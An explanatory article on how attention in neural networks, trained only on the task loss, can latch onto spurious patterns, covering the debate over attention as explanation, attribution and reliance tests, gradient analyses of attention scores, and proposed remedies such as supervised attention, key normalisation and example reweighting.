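# Attention trained only by the task loss: spurious patterns, and whether supervising attention corrects them

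## Attention, the task loss and spurious patterns

Attention is an operation in a neural network that combines many pieces of an input by taking their weighted average. The attention weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each sets how much one word of a text, or one patch of an image, contributes to the model's next computation. Nearly all large language models use attention, and so do many image classifiers. Developers usually train such models only on the error in the final answer, so the models learn whatever attention weights make that error small on the training data. Those weights can favor a detail that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on. Since at least 2016, researchers have tried giving attention its own training target, and they still disagree about what this achieves.

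### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most of these models. A Transformer splits its input into tokens (words or word fragments in text, small square patches in an image) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value.

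Queries and keys serve for matching. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and a high score means that the second token will count for a lot when the network updates the first. The values hold the content that goes into the average. Between the scores and the average comes the softmax, a function that raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are never negative and sum to one. In one line:

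$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that very large dot products leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

If three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 0 as their values and their scores are equal, each gets a weight of one third and the output is 1. Raising the second score by 0.69 changes the weights to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and the output to 1.25. The third token always adds zero to the sum, but any weight it gets reduces the total weight on the other two.

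A head is one such computation with its own three matrices. A layer runs several heads in parallel, passes their combined output through a small feed-forward network and sends the result to the next layer. The original Transformer had eight heads per attention layer, and current models have many more heads and layers in total. "The model's attention" is therefore shorthand for many sets of weights, and anyone who wants to inspect or train them has to choose the layer, the heads and the token being updated.

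### Training on the answer alone

The task loss measures the error of the model's final output. For a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Training computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These parameters include the matrices that produce queries and keys, so training also changes the attention weights. In this end-to-end training, no one specifies what the attention weights should be.

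Attention was trained by the task loss from the start. Engineers tuned the many parts of older translation systems separately. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead trained one network to translate English into French, and the gradient of the translation error also trained the part that computes the attention weights. The resulting weights looked sensible. When the network produced the French word "zone", it put its weight on the English word "Area" and skipped the two words before "Area", although the training data did not mark which words correspond.

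That result is encouraging, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a classifier that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives only images and labels, with no information about what defines either kind of bird. If waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, the classifier can lower its loss by using the water, just as it can by using the bird's shape.

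### Spurious patterns and memorised noise

Suppose a developer trains a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, using reviews from a website where enthusiasts like exclamation marks. Most positive reviews contain one and few negative reviews do. The exclamation mark is then a spurious pattern, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) counts a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. The exclamation mark fails this test because "Dreadful!" is still a negative review. The word "not" passes because negating an adjective changes the sentiment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts it with a film title such as "Titanic", which can go with positive reviews without affecting the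 label. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Water in the background of a photo is spurious for identifying a bird's species, but it is relevant for classifying birds by habitat.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, ran an experiment similar to the exclamation-mark case. They put a comma at the front of 80% of positive beer reviews and a full stop at the front of 80% of negative ones, swapped the marks in the remaining 20%, and left the test reviews unchanged. The models in this experiment have a separate component that selects the words the prediction can use. Two standard models of this type selected the planted punctuation more than 97% of the time when rating the beer's aroma, but only 56% and 23% of the time when rating its palate. So a model can select a spurious pattern almost always on one task and much less often on another, even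 when the pattern is equally strong in the data.

Memorised noise is a different fault. In a training set of thirty reviews, the word "Tuesday" might appear by chance in four positive reviews and no negative ones, or a single mislabelled review might make the model memorise that review's peculiarities. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) distinguish heuristic memorisation (learning a spurious pattern) from example-level memorisation (learning individual examples and their labels). More reviews from the same website would fix the "Tuesday" problem but not the problem with exclamation marks, because the new reviews would contain them too.

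The two faults can also reinforce each other. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature that was easier to learn and agreed with the label in 90% of training cases, and random features unique to each example. Without the random features, the model first learned the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature to fit the remaining 10% of cases, and generalised well. With the random features, it memorised those exceptions instead. The training loss reached zero, which left no pressure to learn the core feature, and the model failed on new exceptions. The set-up is very simple, but it shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly without learning the task.

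### Same-source, shifted and reversed tests

The standard check on a trained model is a test set that the developer splits off at random from the same data. This check catches memorised noise but rarely reveals spurious patterns, because they hold in the test set as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the two classes, so a network's score on images from the same source can't show which of them it uses. The network in the paper used location, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

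A test set from the same source as the training data can still expose a model's reliance on a spurious pattern if the pattern sometimes fails in the training data. The test set will then contain failures too, and scoring those cases separately will reveal the problem. But someone has to know which cases to separate, and when there are few of them, they barely change the average score.

Shifted data can reveal that a model relies on a spurious pattern. Such data comes from a different source, or from the same source with the pattern removed or reversed. A model that uses only exclamation marks scores well on same-source reviews, drops to chance on reviews without the marks, and falls far below chance when the marks accompany negative reviews instead. A model that uses the words scores about the same on all three. The reversed test gives the strongest evidence, because a score well below chance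 means that the output is following the pattern, while a low score on reviews without the marks could have other causes, such as harder reviews.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran such a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then swapped names in the test reviews and left the rest of the text unchanged.

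| Name in the test review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Name that agrees with the label | 96.78% | 87.41% |
| Original name | 84.09% | 69.91% |
| Name that contradicts the label | 54.30% | 33.43% |

The model classified two thirds of the negative reviews as positive once they contained the "positive" actor's name. Only the name differed, so it accounts for the change. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced part of the effect to attention: one head in a late layer gave more weight to the planted names than to random names, and pushed the output towards the matching label. A reversed test can show that a model follows a pattern, but not which component is responsible, and the tester has to think of the pattern beforehand.

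### Attention weights and attention heatmaps

Many computer-vision papers use "attention" to mean a map of the image regions that mattered for an output, which researchers compute from gradients or activations. The best-known method is Grad-CAM. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes it as taking the gradient of one class's score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, averaging that gradient over each map to get one importance number per map, and adding the maps together in proportion to those numbers. Unlike attention weights, which the network uses to produce its output, an attention heatmap of this kind is calculated afterwards to explain the output, and it can be computed for networks that have no attention operation.

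Attention weights are often confused with class-activation heatmaps. *CAMAL* (2026) defines a model's attention as a heatmap, computed with Grad-CAM, and trains it to fall inside the object's outline. *Tell Me Where to Look* (2018) had earlier trained "attention maps" that were also class-activation heatmaps. An audit of the literature, *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), found several methods called Grad-CAM that apply gradients directly to attention weights, which produces a hybrid. Even *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a change to the attention formula itself, uses class-activation maps to illustrate where standard attention concentrates.

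The choice of map can change the conclusion. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) studied a model that outlines foot ulcers in photographs and compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. Grad-CAM matched the wound better. Attention rollout was better at picking out the pixels whose removal or restoration changed the output, although the difference over 200 images was small (effect size 0.15). So a map that covers the right region may not describe the model's computation more accurately, and success in training heatmaps may not carry over to attention weights.

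### Rationales, attribution and reliance

Supervising attention requires a target, usually a human rationale, which is the set of words or regions that a person marked as the reason for a label. In "The plot is thin and the acting dreadful!", an annotator would probably mark "thin" and "dreadful" but not the exclamation mark. Annotators differ, so *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it.

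An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. Grad-CAM is one example, and many researchers have read attention weights in the same way. Different methods often disagree about the same input. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate over attention as an explanation, describes models that put a significant share of their attention on punctuation. Those attention weights do not show whether the predictions depended on the punctuation.

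That dependence is called reliance, and it is measured by changing or removing the feature and observing how much the output changes. *Belief-Sim* (2026), for instance, measures the share of predictions that flip when a suspect feature is removed and the average change in the probability of the original answer.

A pattern that correlates strongly with the label in the data may not affect a model's predictions, so its effect has to be measured. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that predicted the label in the training data, edited each one out while preserving the meaning, and checked how the predictions changed. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on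 six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by ten in the data but had no such effect on either model's predictions. Removing a pattern also disturbs other properties of the sentence, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of the pattern itself.

The question is whether training attention directly can move a model's reliance from spurious patterns to the features that define the task, and whether this improves accuracy on shifted data. One view is that attention needs its own target, as in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), because the task loss does not distinguish a genuine feature from a spurious one that predicts the label equally well. A second view is that the task loss is enough, since attention weights are only a means to the answer and good training will put them where they are useful. A third is that the fault is real but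 should be corrected elsewhere, for example in the training data or the final classification layer.

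## Whether attention shows what a model used, and why that is not what it should use

The case for giving attention an outside target starts from a short argument:

1. Attention weights are a product of training.
2. At best, they record which inputs the model drew on.
3. A record of what a model used contains no standard for what it should have used.
4. That standard must therefore come from outside the model.

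Developers need a standard for what a model should use whether they correct its attention weights or its training data. Researchers have disagreed mostly about whether attention weights show what a model used. The need for a standard doesn't depend on the answer, because weights that don't show what a model used are no better as a guide to what it should use. But the answer does matter for the remedy, because if attention weights can change while what the model relies on stays the same, training them may achieve little.

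### How tightly training fixes the weights

Models trained on the same data with the same task loss can end up with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained eight copies of a text classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. The copies had similar attention weights on short sentences from film reviews, but their weights varied a lot on hospital notes of patients without diabetes.

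They also trained classifiers with all attention weights fixed at equal values. In separating business news from world news, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When the weights affect the result this little, the task loss can constrain their values only weakly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, researchers commonly displayed a text with its attention weights as coloured highlights and presented this as an explanation of the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output. It mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text in order and give each word a vector that also contains information about its neighbours.

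They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this with a ranking by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. An agreement score of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Average agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes, and from 0.50 to 0.79 with a simpler network that processes each word separately.

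Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 1 would mean a positive review. For a large share of texts, they found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words decide those cases.

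The three tokens with values 1, 2 and 0 show why such alternatives are easy to find. Suppose the first is a core token such as "superb", the second a spurious token such as an exclamation mark, and the third a filler such as "the". Equal weights give an output of 1. So do weights of 1, 0 and 0, which use only the core token, and weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which leave it out. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average film review in one of these datasets has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to one number.

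The same example separates weight from reliance. Suppose a token has weight $a_i$ and value $v_i$, and the weighted average is $m$. Deleting the token and rescaling the other weights so that they sum to one changes the output by

$$m' - m = \frac{a_i\,(m - v_i)}{1 - a_i}$$

The three tokens have equal attention weights, but deleting each one affects the output differently. Deleting the spurious token lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and deleting the filler raises it to 1.5. Deleting the core token changes nothing, because its value equals the average.

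Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran this kind of deletion on trained classifiers of reviews and questions. In models that compute attention over the sentences of a text, they separately deleted the sentence with the highest weight and another sentence chosen at random. In 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the predicted class. They then ranked items by attention and by gradient, and deleted them in each order, highest first, until the class changed. In every model that mixes information between neighbouring words before the attention step, the gradient ranking changed the class with fewer deletions than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

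Jain and Wallace saw the same contrast, so the mixing of information from different words is probably a large part of the problem. The vector at the position of "movie" may already contain information from "dreadful" next to it, in which case the weight on that position doesn't measure attention to "movie" alone.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights separately for every text, so perhaps no trained network would produce those weights. To test this, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while moving their attention weights as far as possible from the original ones. The networks did both, though their weights moved less than in the text-by-text search. On full film reviews, one such network reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with very different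 attention weights.

They then asked whether the new weights were any use to another network. They gave them to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
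| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, so ordinary training does put information about the words into them. The altered weights were a poor guide on three of the four, although the networks that produced them classified well. These results give both sides some support, because attention weights are usually informative, but a network can predict just as well with uninformative ones. The test only measures whether the weights pick out words that predict the label in the same kind of data, so an exclamation mark would pass as easily as "dreadful" if it predicted the label equally well.

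In the later studies that Bibal and colleagues reviewed in 2022, whether attention showed what a model used depended on the task. Changing the learned weights made models much worse at translation and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the model has to relate two texts, but not at classifying a single text. Other explanation methods also agreed only slightly with each other, so their low correlations with attention are weaker evidence against it. The review distinguishes faithful explanations, which match the model's computation, from plausible ones, which convince a reader. People readily accept high-attention words as plausible reasons, but that is not evidence of faithfulness, since researchers have trained models to put little attention on words that the models still use.

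### Planted features

A basic weakness of comparing attention with gradients is that nobody knows the true importance of each word. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built data in which they did know it. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so the original text could not predict them. Then they changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Any model that does well on this data has to use the articles.

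The recurrent model reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than an even spread would give them. Their average share over eleven training runs was 10.3%. In a variant where only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, attention varied widely between runs. One model attended almost entirely to the articles that matched the label, while others gave extra weight to the uninformative ones.

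This is the clearest evidence that attention can fail to reveal a spurious pattern even when the model depends on nothing else. Mixing may again be the cause, since a recurrent network can carry information about an article to other positions, but that wouldn't help someone inspecting the weights to find out what the model uses. Heatmaps and similar methods for images also performed poorly. Zhou and colleagues planted watermarks, blurs and other changes in bird photographs, and the best of five methods placed 69% of its attribution in the changed region when that region covered 40% of the image.

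### Removing tokens one at a time

Removing parts of the input is a more direct way to find out what a model used. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) did this for models that split an image into 196 patches. These models accept any number of patches, so a tester can remove one instead of painting over it. Painting over part of an image can mislead, as when an older type of network classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball.

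For each patch, they recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct label fell when they dropped it. Call this influence $z_i$. They compared the patches inside and outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object:

$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{outside}} z_i}{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{inside}} z_i}$$

A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second score, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maxima.

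Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, leaving out images in which the box fills almost the whole frame. They compared three models with the same architecture. One was trained on labels, one (MAE) to reconstruct missing parts of images, and one (DINO) to match the outputs of a teacher network without labels. On images that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the label-trained model, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. On images that at least one got wrong, the means were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.83. In some high-scoring images, the influential patches covered a watermark.

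Kang and colleagues then computed the same scores from attention weights, which takes a single pass through the model instead of one for every patch. The M-TSI from attention correlated with the M-TSI from patch removal at about 0.6 for DINO and between 0.24 and 0.40 for the other two models. Grad-CAM heatmaps did worse than attention in almost every comparison. They conclude that attention maps are useful for illustration but not for measuring what a model used.

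By 2026 the dispute had no general answer. Attention weights are a good guide to what some models use and a poor guide for others, even with the same architecture, and the only way to find out is to change the input and observe the effect. Kang and colleagues tested only image models, so their figures don't apply to large language models. Bibal and colleagues had already noted that few studies in the debate examined models with many attention heads.

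### Why a record of use is not a standard

Even a perfect method for finding out what a model used could not separate spurious patterns from legitimate ones, because the difference depends on the task. The water behind a bird is spurious for identifying the bird but relevant for identifying its habitat. If every waterbird in a photo collection is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels for the two tasks agree on every photo, and training on either task can produce the same network with the same attention weights. Examining that network therefore cannot show whether it should use the water.

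Real datasets usually contain exceptions, such as a duck on a lawn, so a model can reach a lower task loss by relying on the bird rather than the background. But the standard for what the model should use then comes from the labels on those exceptions, which people wrote.

Inspection is useful when someone already suspects a pattern. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on bird photos with artificial backgrounds and measured how well Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the bird's outline. As the share of birds on the matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the heatmap score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The heatmaps revealed the problem only because the researchers had the outlines and had decided beforehand that the background shouldn't count.

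Their method is weaker when two features share a location. In photos of faces, the heatmaps for "eyeglasses" and "male" overlapped strongly (0.86 out of 1), although the predictions for the two labels correlated at only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues then trained separate networks on faces with and without glasses. On faces with glasses, the heatmap for "male" moved to the mouth. This suggests that the original networks had used different features in the same region, rather than using one label to predict the other, as the overlap might imply. A map of locations cannot show whether the network used shape, colour or texture, and neither can attention weights over image patches.

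A high score from patch removal also needs interpretation. The class "space bar" had one of the highest M-TSI scores for all three of Kang and colleagues' models, even on correctly classified images. The annotators' box covers only the space bar, but the models used the rest of the keyboard. Deciding whether the keyboard is a spurious cue requires a judgement about the task. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure reliance on anything outside the box, which is only a proxy for reliance on spurious features.

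Kang and colleagues also tried to do without the boxes by treating the patches with the highest attention as the object. At the best setting, the resulting scores correlated with the box-based ones at 0.67 to 0.84 for A-TSI and 0.20 to 0.57 for M-TSI. This comes close to getting a standard from the model itself. But they needed the boxes to learn how well the method worked, and if a model's attention were highest on the background, the method would count the background as the object.

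### Where an outside standard could come from

Human rationales, the obvious candidate for what a model should use, record what a person would use. Zhou and colleagues point out that people and models can reach the same answer by different routes. A model that predicts cancer well may be using a real signal that isn't yet part of medical knowledge, and training its attention towards doctors' marks would then discourage it from using that signal. People also differ in what they mark. In one study in Bibal and colleagues' review, people who highlighted the important words in a text agreed only about 70% of the time.

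Object masks, which outline the object in an image, leave less to opinion. But they mark a place rather than a feature, so a watermark printed across a bird counts as part of the bird. They also exclude context that may be legitimate. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, and a model may have to use the rest of the scene to recognise it. The boundaries can also be arbitrary. In one ImageNet photo of rapeseed, the annotators' box covers a few plants, while in another it covers the whole field.

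A stronger teacher model could supply attention targets without any annotators. But the teacher's attention also comes from training, so the argument about the student applies to the teacher too. In Kang and colleagues' test, many of the highest-scoring classes were the same for all three models, which suggests that a different model may share the patterns that come from the data. Where attention is a poor measure of influence, the student would also be copying an attention map that doesn't show what the teacher used.

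The remaining option is to edit the input, for instance by swapping the background or deleting the exclamation mark, and require that the answer stay the same. Such edits measure reliance better than attention weights do, but the tester still has to decide, for each pattern, whether the answer should change. Zhou and colleagues argue that for almost all datasets nobody can anticipate every artifact. Single edits can also miss a pattern that appears twice. If a review has two exclamation marks and either is enough for a positive label, deleting one changes nothing, and the model appears not to use them.

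## How training on the task loss alone can fix attention on a spurious pattern

Training on the task loss raises a token's attention score whenever more weight on that token would improve the answers to the training examples. If attending to an exclamation mark improves those answers more than attending to "superb" does, the exclamation mark gains weight, and "superb" can lose weight even though "superb" is genuine evidence for the label.

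### The gradient on an attention score

Take one attention head with one output. Token $i$ has score $s_i$, weight $a_i$ and value $v_i$, and the output is the weighted average $o=\sum_j a_j v_j$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$. Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i}=a_j(\delta_{ij}-a_i)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

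$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\sum_j (g\cdot v_j)\,a_j(\delta_{ij}-a_i)=a_i\,g\cdot(v_i-o)$$

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so a score with a negative gradient rises. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive the same formula in different notation in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, and call $-g\cdot(v_i-o)$ the token's advantage. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) explains that a score rises only if the token's value does more to reduce the error than the current weighted average. A token that points towards the right answer can therefore still lose weight if the average already points there more strongly.

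In the three-token example, the review is positive, and the values are 1 for the core token "superb", 2 for the exclamation mark and 0 for the filler "the". With logistic loss, $L=\log(1+e^{-o})$, and its derivative with respect to the output $o$ is $g=-1/(1+e^{o})$. Equal scores give $o=1$ and $g=-0.269$. The gradient on the exclamation mark's score is $\tfrac13\times(-0.269)\times(2-1)=-0.090$, so gradient descent raises that score. The filler's gradient is +0.090, so its score falls. The score of "superb" doesn't change, because its value equals the average and its gradient is therefore zero.

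Suppose training has brought the weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The output is 1.6, which is above the core token's value. The core token's gradient is +0.020, so its score now falls too.

Suppose the exclamation mark is replaced with a punctuation mark that accompanied negative reviews in training and has the value −2. The review is still positive, but with the same attention weights the output is $0.2-1.4=-1.2$, and the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.23. If all the weight were on "superb", the probability would be 0.73.

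| Weights (core, spurious, filler) | Spurious value | Output | Gradient on core score | Gradient on spurious score | Gradient on filler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.090 | +0.090 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 | +0.020 | −0.047 | +0.027 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.338 | +0.430 | −0.092 |

The training loss does not reveal this. On the original review, it is lower with all the weight on the exclamation mark (0.127) than with all of it on "superb" (0.313).

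The last row also shows the effect of including reviews like this one in the training data. If negative reviews mirror the positive ones, with core and spurious values of −1 and −2, such an exception pushes the spurious token's score down about nine times as hard as an ordinary review pushes it up. At these weights, one exception for every nine ordinary reviews would roughly stop the rise, and it would also raise the core token's score. But if a network memorises the exceptions, as in the artificial data of Bayat and colleagues, $g$ is close to zero on them and the corrective push disappears.

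The factor $a_i$ causes a further difficulty, because a token with little weight also gets little gradient. If the weights have reached 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, the same exception produces gradients of −0.051 on the core score and +0.068 on the spurious score. Both still have the right sign, but they are less than a sixth of what they were. Govindarajan and colleagues argue that in Transformers generally, once attention concentrates on features that are easy to learn, the other tokens contribute little to the parameter updates, and the spurious features become harder to unlearn.

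### How the values reinforce the weights

So far we have assumed that the exclamation mark has a larger value than "superb", but training can produce that difference too. The gradient on a token's value is $a_i g$, summed over all the examples that contain the token. Suppose all values start at zero, "superb" occurs in 5% of positive reviews and no negative ones, and the exclamation mark occurs in 80% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. If the attention weights are equal, the first update moves the exclamation mark's value 14 times as far as that of "superb", since their net counts per 100 reviews of each class are 70 and 5. The exclamation mark's value moves further because it is much more common, even though "superb" is more reliable evidence.

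*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a theorem to make a similar point about neural networks in general. If the spurious feature is frequent in the data and sufficiently stronger than the core feature, the network learns it faster early in training. The proof uses a simplified model of training (the neural tangent kernel regime), so it doesn't establish how long this difference lasts in a practical network.

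Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which attention weights and values then strengthen each other. A token with a helpful value attracts more attention, and more attention gives it larger value updates, which make its value more helpful still. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in the three-token example, the value gradients are −0.034 for the core token and −0.118 for the exclamation mark, so the exclamation mark's value grows 3.5 times as fast.

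Agarwal and colleagues see this loop as the way ordinary training builds useful computations, and they may well be right. But the equations depend only on how much a value reduces the training loss, so they apply equally to a spurious token. Agarwal and colleagues also note that attention often settles early while the values keep changing. If a model learns a spurious pattern first, its attention may settle before the core token's value has grown.

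In a real Transformer, the values are less independent than three separate numbers. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* points out that each value comes from multiplying the token's vector by a matrix that all tokens share, and that updates accumulate in that matrix. An update that adjusts the exclamation mark's value therefore also changes the values of other tokens. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) links the sharpness of attention to the learning speed of the query and key matrices relative to that of the value matrix.

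### A toy task with a cue that always works

In the three-token example, attending to the spurious token gives the lowest training loss. Govindarajan and colleagues built a toy task where attending to a spurious token does not give the lowest loss, but many of their models still got stuck doing so.

The input is a sequence of vectors, each made up of ten real numbers and a code for one of ten possible answers. One vector holds the correct answer. In every example, its ten numbers come from a different distribution from those of the other vectors, which is a robust cue. In about half of the examples, its numbers also lie close to a fixed vector $b$, which gives the model an easier way to find it. The answer's position is a weaker cue, since the most common position holds the answer about 20% of the time.

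They trained Transformers with one layer and one head, using five versions of the data, five random starting points, and a range of learning rates and weight decays. The trained models fell into three groups:

| Outcome | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | Chance (10%) | Chance (10%) |
| Biased | 50–80% | 20–40% |
| Correct | Above 90% | Above 90% |

The biased models still made many errors on the training data, and learning the robust cue would have removed most of them. So the right solution had a lower task loss, but gradient descent didn't reach it. This is a different problem from the one posed by a dataset in which the spurious pattern always agrees with the label, and better optimisation might fix it without supervising attention.

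Govindarajan and colleagues trace the failure to the lengths (norms) of the query and key vectors. The dot product of a query and a key equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Lengthening a query therefore sharpens that token's attention, while lengthening a key raises its score for every query that points in roughly its direction. In the failed runs with standard attention, the keys of answer vectors near $b$ grew longer during training, while the keys of the other answer vectors stayed about as long as those of vectors without the answer. Long queries and long keys also lengthen each other, because the update to a key is a weighted sum of queries and the update to a query is a weighted sum of keys.

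QUEST, the modified attention proposed by Govindarajan and colleagues, normalises every key to length one and leaves the queries unchanged. According to third-party notes on the paper, it reached the correct solution in 58% of runs, compared with 25% for standard attention and 49% for a version that normalises only the queries. Normalising both queries and keys, an existing method for stabilising large image models, succeeded in about 0% of runs.

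That last result probably reflects the task more than the method. The length of an input vector gives an initial clue to where the answer is, and normalising both sides discards that clue. The 58% is also far from a full fix, so growing keys are only part of the explanation. QUEST also brought modest accuracy gains on real images, but those experiments did not isolate a known spurious pattern as the toy task does.

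### Attention as a code for the label

In all these examples, a token's weight affects the output through the token's value. The weights can also carry information themselves. Suppose a model puts all its attention weight on the first word of positive reviews and on the last word of negative ones. The later layers can predict the label from which word has the weight, whatever the two words mean. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut.

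They tested for it with film reviews. They added four meaningless default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to each review and allowed attention only to these and the review's first five tokens. However, the query encoded the whole review, so the part of the model that computes the weights had enough information to predict the label by itself. An encoder then turned the weighted tokens into a prediction. The default tokens were the same in every review, so a model whose attention picked out evidence should have given them almost no weight.

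With an encoder that just adds up the weighted tokens, the models put 68.3% of their attention on default tokens in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. In positive reviews nearly all of this went to "A", and in negative reviews it went to "B", "C" and "D". This split probably came from small chance differences in the word vectors, which Bai and colleagues had kept fixed. The vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three letters are closer to "bad".

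Bai and colleagues explain this with an analogy from causal inference. Uranium miners may live as long as other people, but this doesn't show that uranium mining is harmless, because miners tend to be stronger than average to begin with. Only random assignment would make the comparison fair. In an attention model, the weights correspond to the treatment, and the layers after attention have to learn how well the highlighted words predict the label. But the weights depend on the review, and therefore on its label, so the comparison is unfair. The later layers learn to infer the label from which words are highlighted, and the attention layer learns to highlight words in a way that lets them do this.

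Their first remedy restores the random assignment. They train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze those layers, and only then train the attention. Their second remedy keeps the learned weights but counts each training example with the factor

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ the set of attention weights. If the weights alone make the label easy to guess, $P(y\mid m)$ is high and the example counts for less. Under some simplifying assumptions, this gives the same expected loss as data in which weights and labels are unrelated. A second classifier has to estimate $P(y\mid m)$ during training.

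The share of attention on the default tokens changed as follows. The other encoder, a recurrent convolutional network, takes word positions into account.

| Encoder | Training | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Ordinary | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| Sum | Random attention first | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| Sum | Reweighted examples | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Ordinary | 17.0% | 85.2% |
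| Recurrent convolutional | Random attention first | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Recurrent convolutional | Reweighted examples | 20.5% | 20.8% |

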